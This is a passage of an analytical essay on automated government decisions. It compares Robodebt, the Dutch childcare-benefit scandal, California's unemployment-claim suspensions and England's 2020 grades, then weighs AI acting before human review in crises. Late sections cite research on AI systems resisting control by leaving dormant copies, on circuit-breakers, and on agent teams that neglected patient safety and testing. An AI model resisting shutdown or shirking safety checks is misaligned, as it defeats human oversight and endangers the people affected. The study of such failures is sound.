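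The pupils were also better placed to complain. They all received their results on the same morning, and they had parents, teachers and head teachers to speak for them. The unemployed Californians had no institution to speak for them, and an accusation of fraud made them less credible. Some spoke out, but the legislature could not judge how widespread the problem was because EDD had been reporting far fewer rejected claims than there were. EDD told legislators that it had found 705,000 claims ineligible by June 2021, but left out most of the 3.4 million it had disqualified because people had not sent in documents or EDD had not processed the documents.

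England could fall back on teachers' grades, which the exam boards already held for every pupil. Switching to them lowered nobody's grade. California had no comparable fallback. If EDD had restored all the suspended payments, it would have resumed paying some criminals. Its staff could not check 1.1 million identities by hand, and their record was poor. When people appealed against disqualifications over missing documents, judges overturned 78 per cent of the disqualifications. EDD could still have resumed payments provisionally while it checked, or avoided the problem by giving people a few weeks' warning.

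Political authority explains less of the difference. Williamson had commissioned the grades, and he and Ofqual could withdraw them nationwide with one announcement. But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was in charge of EDD and could presumably have ordered it to lift the suspension. He had less reason to do so, because he would have had to answer for any restored payments that went to criminals, while higher grades cost the British government little money straight away. EDD was already under attack for having paid benefits in the names of about 45,000 prisoners.

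That pressure continued after the emergency. In February 2022 Newsom's administration asked for tens of millions of dollars to keep its anti-fraud software. Chas Alamo of the Legislative Analyst's Office advised against it, because the federal programme that had attracted nearly all the fraud had ended. Farias replied that identity theft had not ended. Jim Cooper, a state assembly member, sided with her, saying, "Extraordinary times call for extraordinary means." EDD kept the Thomson Reuters software and estimated that it stopped US$126 million in fraud in 2022, about 3 per cent of the previous year's figure.

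In January 2022, a year after the suspension, EDD had Thomson Reuters adjust the software's rules so that they would affect fewer legitimate claimants. The California State Auditor had found that EDD was not monitoring how well its anti-fraud tools worked, and a 2021 law requires it to report on this every year. EDD still could not examine everything about the software, because some of the information belonged to the vendor.

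## What the cases share and how far automation was the cause

In all four cases, a public body applied a general assumption to a large group and let the result take effect before anyone had fairly examined individual cases. DHS assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight, and Toeslagen assumed that the clients of a suspect agency were fraudsters. EDD treated flagged claims as criminal until claimants proved otherwise, and Ofqual assumed that a school's pupils would do about as well as earlier pupils had. The role of automation varied a good deal between the cases.

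| | Robodebt's OCI | Dutch childcare benefit | California's suspensions | England's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer did | Averaged income, calculated the debt and issued the notice unless the person supplied evidence it accepted | Scored applications for manual checks; people chose the CAF groups | Flagged claims; EDD stopped payments without individual review | Set most grades from each school's past results and the teachers' rankings |
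| Who could overrule it | Compliance officers and tribunal members, one debt at a time | Officials and judges, who mostly considered themselves bound by the all-or-nothing rule | EDD staff, once the claimant had proved their identity | Those deciding appeals, after results day |
| Who had to prove what | Recipients: their earnings in each fortnight, up to six years back | Parents: all their childcare costs and their own contribution | Claimants: their identity | Pupils: nothing beforehand, but a wrong grade stood unless an appeal succeeded |
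| Who saw the errors first | DSS lawyers, in 2014 | Parents, and by 2012 officials | Claimants who lost their payments | Pupils and teachers |
| Who could stop it | Ministers, department heads and the Federal Court | Ministers, Toeslagen's managers and the Council of State | EDD and the governor | Ofqual and the education secretary |

### How a small error share becomes a large number

The number of wrong decisions an agency issues before it stops depends on how many decisions it makes each week, what share are wrong, and how many weeks it takes to stop. DHS planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, or roughly 15,000 a week. If 10 per cent were wrong and DHS took 26 weeks to stop, about 39,000 people would receive a wrong decision (15,000 × 0.10 × 26).

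Under the old process, officers investigated about 20,000 cases a year, or 385 a week. With the same error rate and the same delay, they would have made about 1,000 wrong decisions. This comparison assumes that officers are no more accurate than the software, so an unnoticed mistake reaches fewer people only because officers work more slowly.

An error rate of 10 per cent is generous to Robodebt, because 76 per cent of the people subject to the OCI had debts based on averaging. If all of those debts count as wrong, the same calculation gives about 296,000 errors. DHS fell short of its planned rate, raising unlawful debts against about 433,000 people in more than four years, but it also took far longer than 26 weeks to stop.

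An agency that relies on complaints to find its errors will probably underestimate the share of its decisions that are wrong. In 2016 DHS sent OCI debt notices to 126,571 people, according to Glenn, whose office received 241 complaints about OCI debts between November 2016 and January 2017. That is about one complaint for every 525 people sent a notice. If 10 per cent of the notices were wrong, fewer than 2 per cent of the people who received them complained to the ombudsman in those months, although some will have complained to DHS instead.

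Even so, objections can overwhelm the people who review them. At the planned rate and a 10 per cent error share, 1,500 people a week receive a wrong decision. Suppose half of them object and nobody else does. An office that can investigate 385 cases a week then receives 750 objections and falls behind by 365 each week. After 26 weeks it has a backlog of 9,490 cases, which would take almost 25 weeks to clear even if no more objections arrived. The backlog makes everyone in the queue wait longer for a correction and, as in California, delays the count of wrong decisions.

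California and England issued their decisions all at once, so a quick halt could shorten the harm but not reduce the number of people affected. California's EDD had suspended about 600,000 legitimate claims before it received any objections. An agency that issues decisions this way has to find its errors before it issues them.

### Did automation cause the harm?

One explanation is that automation caused the harm, because officials working by hand could never have wronged so many people. A rival explanation is that bad law, savings targets and suspicion of claimants caused it, and computers only increased the number of people harmed.

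The Dutch evidence mostly supports the rival explanation. People staffed the CAF teams, officials adopted the all-or-nothing rule, and judges upheld it. The House of Representatives inquiry of 2024 blamed laws that erased the distinction between mistakes and fraud, and budget cuts that the government believed would have no bad consequences. It treated the use of data as one cause among several. Computerisation had increased the government's demand for data, and agencies made matters worse by sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores.

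Australian ministers also encouraged unjustified suspicion of welfare fraud. According to notes released by PM&C, the prime minister's department, the evidence before the Royal Commission showed that such fraud was minuscule, but ministers had given a different impression.

Income averaging also predated the OCI. According to a Royal Commission passage republished by Self-Employed Australia, a group that represents independent contractors, officers had often averaged income with the recipient's agreement. They stopped seeking that agreement a year before the software took over.

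The case numbers give a rough idea of how much each change contributed. Officers handled about 20,000 cases a year before they stopped writing to employers and 100,000 in roughly the first year afterwards. DHS then planned to handle 783,000 a year with the OCI. On paper, abandoning the search for evidence accounted for most of the first, fivefold increase, and automation was to increase the number a further eightfold.

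In practice, automation may have added much less. If officers had continued to handle 100,000 cases a year until November 2019, they would have completed about 430,000. If 76 per cent of those had ended in an averaged debt, as under the OCI, there would have been about 330,000 such debts, roughly three-quarters of the actual number of unlawful debts.

This calculation assumes that DHS would have kept paying the officers, which is doubtful. It had left most discrepancies alone because investigating them by hand cost too much. According to the Royal Commission, removing compliance officers from most cases was critical to the predicted savings. DHS had also been able to store unexamined discrepancies since 2010–11, so a cheap process could work through years of old files. The promise of automation was therefore part of the reason for the scheme. But the first efficiency Glenn lists is that DHS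 would stop asking employers for information, a change that didn't require a computer.

England's grades fit neither explanation well. Nobody suspected the pupils of fraud, and the government was not trying to save money. The statistical model was itself the rule that denied a strong pupil an A*, so it makes little sense to ask whether the policy or the automation was at fault. In California, the fraud was real and enormous, and the software helped to find it. The harm came from EDD's decision to stop payments before checking the claims.

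CAF 11 shows that officials can wrong hundreds of families without an automated decision. In Robodebt, DHS's use of averaging made the debts unlawful, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging was also inaccurate. Automation made it affordable to apply this method to people whose files DHS would otherwise have left alone. It also meant that fewer officers read the files, and Colleen Taylor had noticed the problem by reading them.

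### How computers spread suspicion in the Netherlands

Computers did more than add scale at the Dutch tax authority. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) analyses the authority using systems-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering. The method models an organisation as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback. Analysts use it to find conflicting instructions or missing feedback, which can cause an accident even if every part works as designed.

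The researchers found three such weaknesses. Several divisions could enter and change warnings in the authority's central database of risk signals, and each followed its own procedures. A caseworker who saw a warning could not tell who had registered it, who had changed it or whether anyone had acted on it.

The authority also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once somebody was on the list, the authority's risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker for a manual check. Until 2019, staff also used data from the list to train and test those models. Being on the list therefore led to more checks, which increased the chance that an official would wrongly conclude that the person had committed fraud. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

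The third weakness was a misunderstanding about a tick box labelled "1x1". Staff ticked it for cases that needed further assessment, including those of people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return. Caseworkers at the national debt collection centre had been told something else and believed the tick meant proven fraud, so they treated these people as having no right to a personal payment plan.

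Enbergs and colleagues do not estimate how many people each weakness harmed, and much of their evidence comes from a 2021 investigation by the consultancy PwC. But their analysis suggests that computers did more than add scale. An official's suspicion, which on paper might have stayed in one file, lasted for years in the database and reached colleagues who did not know where it came from or, in the case of the tick box, what it meant.

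### Whether a person in the process is enough

Governments often promise that a person will make the final decision. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can supervise algorithms effectively. He concludes from the evidence that people mostly cannot, and that the promise therefore makes a faulty system look safe and shifts blame from the agency to its frontline staff.

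One common worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a result because a computer produced it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three Dutch experiments. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, did not show that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

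Participants in the second experiment were, however, more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and it found no ethnic bias either. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. These results are only partly reassuring, because people who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still trust both too much.

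*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found a larger difference when 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the pupil's five answers were correct, which showed that the fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. When the 5 was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' corrected marks were still about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. When it supposedly came from an AI system, the gap was about 0.3 points, or 22 per cent, larger. When the 5 was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference. The exercise was invented, so the teachers' answers had no consequences. Still, Robodebt and the Dutch reclaims also erred on the harsh side, where the teachers corrected the AI system's marks less fully than a colleague's.

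*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to benefits work. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Caseworkers without help got 49 per cent right. The others saw a suggested answer to each question, supposedly from a chatbot, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were correct. Near-perfect suggestions raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and even poor ones raised it by 8.

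But the caseworkers were bad at catching mistakes. On the questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, caseworkers answered 38 per cent correctly without help, and seeing a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 points. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone. Their opinion of the chatbot was almost unrelated to its accuracy. They also rejected many correct suggestions, so even those who saw only correct ones got 65 per cent of the hard questions right.

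These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and a multiple-choice test leaves out much of their job. Still, the experiment shows that advice can improve people's decisions on average while making them worse at spotting the adviser's errors. An agency that measured only average accuracy would conclude that its human check was working.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) describes a similar pattern among about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the recommendations in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the system was biased. In interviews, participants often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. DHS officers and Toeslagen's staff were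 under similar pressure from savings targets and from managers who wanted them to find something wrong.

In other research, people resisted algorithms. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of child welfare workers discussing real cases. The workers ignored scores in the middle of the range and rarely changed a decision to match a score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, includes one study in which some judges did better than the algorithm that advised them. It also cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 per cent of cases.

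Resistance to automated recommendations is useful only if people resist the ones that are wrong. The Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’* followed an AI system's advice when it agreed with their own judgement, and explanations of the advice had no effect on their trust. Such officers may correct an error they disagree with but will probably miss one they share. A Toeslagen official who already believed that 80 per cent of a group were fraudsters would have had little reason to question a "high risk" label. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a more worrying result from an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which people supervising an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

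Officers in real offices also work under time pressure, which most of these experiments leave out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every decision by hand turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many. If the officers who used to investigate 385 cases a week had to approve 15,000, a file that used to take a working day would get less than twelve minutes. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) adds that people lose the ability to detect errors when a system does most of the work.

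Office rules can also make it easier for caseworkers to accept a tool's recommendation than to reject it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool listed in a public register as leaving the final say to caseworkers. A participant in the research pointed out that the register could not show caseworkers' working conditions. They might, for instance, be short of time, or have to justify each departure from the recommendation in a report for quality inspectors to check. The scenario was hypothetical, but it shows how caseworkers could have a formal right to disagree that is too burdensome to use.

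Some reviewers have no such right. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives England's grades as an example. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help examine the model, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged with the society only to a limited extent. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the model was applied. The paper recommends that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an agency should treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone.

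The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses. Warning officials about that bias may help people like the Greek teachers, but it would do little for an official who shares the system's prejudice or has twelve minutes for a file. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that there is evidence its human checks work. The public could then review and approve the plan. Few agencies could meet this standard with existing research, but it would have required more from Toeslagen than pointing out that an official read every file.

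### Responsibility spread over many people

Political theorists call it "the problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to a harm that no one seems responsible for it. Robodebt is a clear example, because ministers and the ombudsman accepted other people's assurances that the scheme was legal. Several people behaved badly, but others did roughly what their jobs normally required, and the unlawful debts continued.

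*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test called *tracing*. A system meets it if its behaviour leads back to a person who both understood it and could influence it. In Robodebt, the people who understood the problem best could not change the scheme, and most of those who could have changed it either did not understand the problem or did not want to hear about it.

Technology can make it harder to trace who is responsible for a decision, as the unsigned warnings in the Dutch database did. In California, even the legislature's advisers could not tell who had ordered the suspensions. Responsibility was clearer in England, where the public knew whom to blame for the grades, so Williamson and Ofqual had good reason to act quickly.

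Putting an official at the end of an automated process can make its decisions seem traceable to a responsible person when they are not. The official signs the decision and can be blamed for it, but may not know how the system works or have permission to overrule it. The 2024 Dutch inquiry placed responsibility higher up, with three branches of government jointly. That is fair as history, but it gives parents no particular person to hold to account. The inquiry also recommended making the government itself legally accountable for discriminatory acts, which would not require finding an official who intended the result.

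## What the cases imply for governments using AI in a crisis

In a fast-moving emergency, a government may not have time to examine each case before it acts. Some officials and researchers therefore want AI systems to act first in certain situations, with people reviewing their actions afterwards.

### The case for faster government

Cyberattacks are the usual example. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes attackers using AI can already find weaknesses in minutes instead of weeks. Its planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to probe important networks and defend them in real time. The organisations that own the networks would control the agents. The NCSC also wants agents to repair weaknesses without human help, which no existing system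 can do.

*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* proposes giving defenders legal authority in advance to act within the hours they now have to respond to an attack, with a review afterwards. Luukas Ilves went further in slides for the e-Governance Conference (2025), proposing that AI agents spot early signs of a crisis, simulate how it might develop and launch "machine-speed actions".

AI systems that fail could also cause harm faster than committees can respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the example of many AI agents competing for electricity or money and exhausting the supply before people can intervene. Gruetzemacher would let automatic circuit-breakers disconnect such systems, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices collapse. But shutting down power or other critical infrastructure across a wide area would normally need very reliable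 confirmation of the threat and approval at the highest political level.

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that US agencies should start using advanced AI before a crisis. Possible uses include testing government networks for weaknesses, responding to supply chain disruptions and checking new AI models quickly. An agency without this experience might adopt AI in a hurry after a disaster, when it has the least time to test it. One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay offers no evidence that gradual adoption is safer. California provides a little evidence that it is, since EDD carried out its mass suspension within weeks of hiring Thomson Reuters. Robodebt is evidence against this, because DHS ran a pilot and a year of manual processing before it launched the OCI, and nothing it learned made it stop.

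Delay also harms people directly, as it did the unemployed Californians and the Dutch parents awaiting compensation. With software that read their files accurately, governments could have paid many of them much earlier. Requiring a person to examine every case often harms people in need by making them wait longer.

The urgency of the cyber threat is uncertain. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. However, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

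### The argument from the cases

The argument against acting first has four premises:

1. A system that relies on a wrong assumption repeats the mistake in every case the assumption covers.
2. The agency running the system learns of the mistake late, mainly from the people it has harmed.
3. People who notice the mistake early often cannot stop the system, and people who can stop it have reasons not to.
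4. A crisis makes all of this worse, because agencies have less time for testing and find it harder to back down.

If these are true, a government should not let AI act against people before review unless it has already arranged to correct mistakes quickly.

The point about repetition follows almost from arithmetic alone, as the comparison of the OCI with DHS's old process shows. The evidence on late discovery is more mixed. DHS and EDD relied heavily on the people affected to prove them wrong, but English pupils recognised bad grades on the morning they received them. The best-supported premise is that those who find errors lack the power to stop the system. DSS's lawyers, Toeslagen's legal adviser and an Australian tribunal all identified serious errors but could not end them.

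The claim about crises has the least support because it rests on two emergencies, and in one of them the government reversed its decision in four days. The four cases are also well known because they went wrong, so they can explain how automated decisions fail but can't be used to estimate how often. For example, some of EDD's other anti-fraud measures worked well but attracted far less attention than the mass suspension.

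### Where the comparison is weak

Officers could have spent another month checking old welfare debts without serious harm, so Robodebt is not a good argument against speed in general. Urgency increases the benefit of acting early, but it doesn't make mistakes any faster to correct. A crisis may slow corrections by keeping reviewers busy elsewhere.

The victims also had little power. A bank or hospital disconnected by a mistaken cyber defence would notice at once and complain to somebody who had to listen, so the error should come to light quickly. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, told defenders that some company directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". But the same emergency could also lead a government to freeze bank accounts, stop benefits or turn travellers away. The people wrongly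 affected would be much more like Robodebt's victims, and many would also be suspected of links to an attack.

Crisis actions may also be few, visible and closely watched. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought that leaders in a crisis would probably be reluctant to leave the final decision to AI, so people may well keep control of the largest actions. But there could be a great many smaller ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC wants agents to find and deal with weaknesses "beyond human scale". LawAI, a legal research institute, objects in a blog post that cyber operations can finish within milliseconds, too fast and too opaque for meaningful oversight. It adds that AI could expand a president's emergency powers in practice.

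Publicity does not guarantee careful scrutiny. Dutch reporters and politicians watched benefit fraud closely after the Bulgarian case, and the attention made officials harsher. In a crisis, politicians and journalists are more likely to notice an attack that gets through than a person whose account was frozen by mistake.

### When acting before review pays

A simple calculation can separate cases where speed is justified from cases where it is not. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is right. If it is right, acting at once avoids harm *D*, which would have occurred while people reviewed the case. If it is wrong, the action does harm *h* each day until somebody reverses it after *T* days, so *T* is the correction time. On average, acting before review pays if

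*pD* > (1 − *p*)*hT*

Suppose an alarm is right 90 per cent of the time, waiting would cost 100 units of harm, and a wrong action costs 10 units a day. The left side is 90. The right side is 0.1 × 10 × *T*, or simply *T*, so the agency must be able to correct mistakes in under 90 days. With the same *D* and *h*, less reliable alarms leave much less time:

| Chance that the alarm is right | Correction time must be less than |
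|---|---|
| 99% | 990 days |
| 90% | 90 days |
| 50% | 10 days |
| 10% | about 1 day |

The harm a government can avoid by acting before a review depends on how long the review takes. If trained staff can examine an alarm within an hour, acting first avoids only an hour's worth of harm. A government that pays for faster review therefore has less need to act first.

Robodebt fails this test at any correction time. *D* was close to zero because DHS could have collected a genuine debt just as well after asking the employer for payroll records. The government wanted the savings in its budget sooner, but getting them sooner would not have prevented harm.

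California's suspension probably fails too, though this depends on treating a day's benefit withheld from an honest claimant as being as bad as a day's benefit paid to a criminal. At most about 45 per cent of the 1.1 million claims awaiting verification were fraudulent, and the alternative was to keep paying for three weeks. To pass, EDD therefore had to restore wrongly stopped payments within 17 or 18 days on average. Roughly 190,000 of the 600,000 honest claimants waited more than seven weeks, which alone brings the average delay across all 600,000 to over 15 days.

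By contrast, a defence system that disconnects one office computer for ten minutes could pass the test even if most of its alarms were false. The test does not favour speed or caution in general.

### What the calculation leaves out

The value of *p* may be unknown. Chismon points out that an attacker's software can check whether an attack worked, whereas defenders often have no clear sign of success. A defender who blocks a suspicious connection may never find out whether it was dangerous. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from control should trigger an emergency response.

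An agency can still work out how reliable its alarms would have to be. The two sides of the rule are equal when *p* = *hT* / (*D* + *hT*). If *D* is 100, *h* is 10 and corrections take 30 days, *p* is 300 / 400, so acting first reduces harm only if more than 75 per cent of alarms are right. Officials who cannot estimate *p* exactly may still be able to say whether it is above 75 per cent. If they cannot, they have no basis for claiming that acting first will reduce harm.

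Errors may also be correlated. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and reviewers can reverse 20 wrong actions a day. If the errors are independent, there will be about 100, and the reviewers can reverse them in about five days. But if all 1,000 rely on the same assumption, there may be a 90 per cent chance that all are right and a 10 per cent chance that all are wrong. The expected number of errors is still 100, but if the assumption is wrong, the reviewers will need 50 days to reverse all 1,000 actions.

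The expected harm from shared errors is ten times that from independent errors. Independent errors last about two and a half days on average, for a total of 250 days of wrongful treatment. Shared errors last about 25 days on average and affect 1,000 people, for a total of 25,000 days. Because there is a 10 per cent chance of this happening, the expected total is 2,500 days. Income averaging was a shared assumption of this kind. In a cyberattack, an opponent who understands the alarm could also trigger it deliberately to make the defence cause damage.

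A correction cannot bring back somebody who has died or, in many cases, a home that a family has lost. For such irreversible harm, a fixed loss, *L*, replaces *hT*, and acting first is worthwhile only if *pD* > (1 − *p*)*L*. If *L* is 100 times as large as *D*, the alarm must be right more than 99 per cent of the time. This is one reason Gruetzemacher would generally not use circuit-breakers for widespread shutdowns of power or production, where a false alarm could cut off medical care, food and water.

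The calculation also adds up harms to different people, so ruining a few families could count as better than causing millions a small inconvenience. People therefore need rights that limit what a government may do to any of them. An action can also be unlawful even if the result of the calculation is favourable.

### Safeguards and how they would have worked

Even supporters of faster action often ask for legal authority to be settled before a crisis. Chatham House recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements because decision-makers in a crisis have little time and should not negotiate from scratch. Improvising may also be legally risky. Brookings' *As technology races forward* describes how the US Supreme Court came to require clear authorisation from Congress for a regulation, where a plausible reading of an old statute might once have been enough.

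This safeguard would have stopped Robodebt in 2015, provided ministers saw the lawyers' advice. It would have done less for Dutch parents, because the highest court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. Powers prepared in advance can also outlast the emergency or spread to ordinary administration. The law should therefore specify which actions are permitted, under what conditions, and who reviews them afterwards.

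Slowing a connection or holding a single payment is usually better than deleting data or closing an account, because it is easier to reverse. According to Information Security Buzz, the NCSC advises companies that use AI agents to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The factors in its framework for cyber defenders also include how far an action reaches, how serious and predictable its effects are, and how critical the affected system is.

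Agencies need to judge how reversible an action is by its effects on the person concerned. EDD could easily restore a payment, but doing so did not undo an eviction that had happened in the meantime. By this standard, stopping a poor family's income is a drastic measure, even for a few weeks.

An agency should limit its automated actions to the number its staff can review in time. If reviewers can examine 400 cases a day and the rule allows ten days for correction, the agency should have no more than 4,000 unreviewed actions in force at once. A similar limit would have kept Australia's Online Compliance Intervention far below its 20,000 letters a week. It would also have forced California's Employment Development Department to suspend claims in batches, and reviewing the first batch would have shown how many honest people were on the list.

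A single cap on all automated actions would be a mistake, because an attack will continue whether or not reviewers can keep up. Blocking a suspicious internet address for a few minutes does little harm, so an agency could allow many such blocks. Freezing a person's income should count towards a strict limit. When the agency reached that limit, its staff would have to decide which cases mattered most or bring in more reviewers.

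A named person should be able to stop the system. NCSC guidance reported by Greenberg recommends defining people's roles before connecting an agent to real systems, and ensuring that those responsible can intervene. But ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* describes a military operator who was nominally in control yet in practice "functioned as a witness". Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini make a similar argument about military systems that only advise in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. Time pressure and opaque software can keep people from exercising real control even when they have the formal authority to decide.

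The ministers and department heads who could have stopped Robodebt had promised savings or relied on others' assurances. The person named to stop an AI system should therefore not depend on the system meeting its targets, and should receive error figures directly. Stopping a system can also be dangerous if it switches off a defence during an attack. Gruetzemacher recommends that a circuit-breaker disconnect the AI system by default if the breaker is compromised. For a debt system, the safe default is to stop collecting money. A hospital may need a manual backup before it can safely disconnect a system. Staff therefore have to choose the default in advance and practise it.

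An automatic expiry date ends a scheme if nobody decides to renew it. With a six-month limit, Robodebt's Online Compliance Intervention would have expired in January 2017 unless somebody signed a renewal. A signature alone might not have been enough, since Finn Pratt vouched for the scheme's legality without checking. A renewal should therefore require written legal advice and the results of a random sample of cases.

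Letting restrictions on an AI system expire could be harmful if the system is actively resisting control. Gruetzemacher warns that such a system might leave dormant copies behind and start again once people relax the restrictions, so these should stay until people have confirmed that the threat is over. A deadline can allow for this by requiring a new decision instead of automatically reconnecting the system. But if the state has frozen a person's money, it should release the money at the deadline unless officials have found evidence against that person.

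Colleen Taylor and Sandra Palmen both reported serious problems to managers who had an interest in not hearing about them. Somani and colleagues recommend disclosure channels and whistleblower protection at AI companies. Government staff need the same, including a way to report errors to someone outside the agency running the system. An outside channel can still fail. Australia's ombudsman received plenty of complaints but accepted the department's assurances about the law. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that California, New York and the EU now require reports of AI incidents, but adds that "reporting is not response". Whoever receives the reports should get independent legal advice and be able to suspend the system while investigating.

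Vaintrob warns that agencies drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they need them most. Legal authority, expiry dates and a responsible person take little time during an emergency if an agency has arranged them beforehand. The cap on volume is more likely to be dropped, because it restricts the agency when the pressure to act is greatest. It would help to build the cap into the software and let only somebody outside the operating team raise it.

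Agencies also need to practise correcting errors. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments already have many scenarios for AI crises but have not turned them into statements of what they must be able to do. For example, a government might state that an agency must be able to reverse 10,000 wrong suspensions within a week. The agency could test this in an exercise, and if it failed, it would know that its value for *T* was too optimistic.

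### When AI does the checking

AI could relieve much of the shortage of reviewers. A system that read every payslip and letter might correct an error in minutes, which would make it acceptable in many more cases to act first and review later. It could also check the cases of people who never complain. DHS's file on Ms H contained the evidence that cleared her, and a competent AI system could have found it before the department sent her a bill.

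An AI checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a system makes 15,000 decisions a week and 10 per cent are wrong. A checker that misses one error in ten leaves 150 wrong decisions, while one that shares the system's assumptions and misses eight in ten leaves 1,200. A checker instructed to apply DHS's business rules would have approved averaged debts as long as the arithmetic was correct. To find that averaging was not a lawful basis for the debts, it would have needed the Social Security Act and a reason to question its instructions.

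Using several AI agents may not solve this. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to try to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to US$1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so they could see from the software's results which goal the agents had favoured. In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

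With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A government therefore could not predict how a team would behave from the model's general ability or from how safely the model behaves alone.

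The researchers attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Using another AI model to read the agents' records, they found that teams tested the finished software less often, discovered the danger to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. Agents mostly kept to their assigned part of the work, as many of the officials around Robodebt had done.

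Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewing agents, coders who checked each other, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team.

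For a government, this suggests giving one AI checker the whole case and the power to hold a decision, instead of having several checkers each approve one step. The evidence is limited to Claude models and to teams writing software or business proposals, so the same arrangement may not work for benefit decisions. The experiments also used a single agent's behaviour as the standard for good behaviour, so a safety lead that restores this standard can still make the same mistakes as the single agent.

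People would therefore still have to check the checker's work. They could review a random sample of its decisions and regularly give it cases they know to be wrong, including debts calculated by averaging the income of people with irregular work. The share of these known errors it missed would give a measured error rate for the calculation, and a sudden rise would be a reason to stop the system. This would take far fewer people than reading every file, but the reviewers would need access to the original evidence and enough legal knowledge to notice when the rule itself was wrong.
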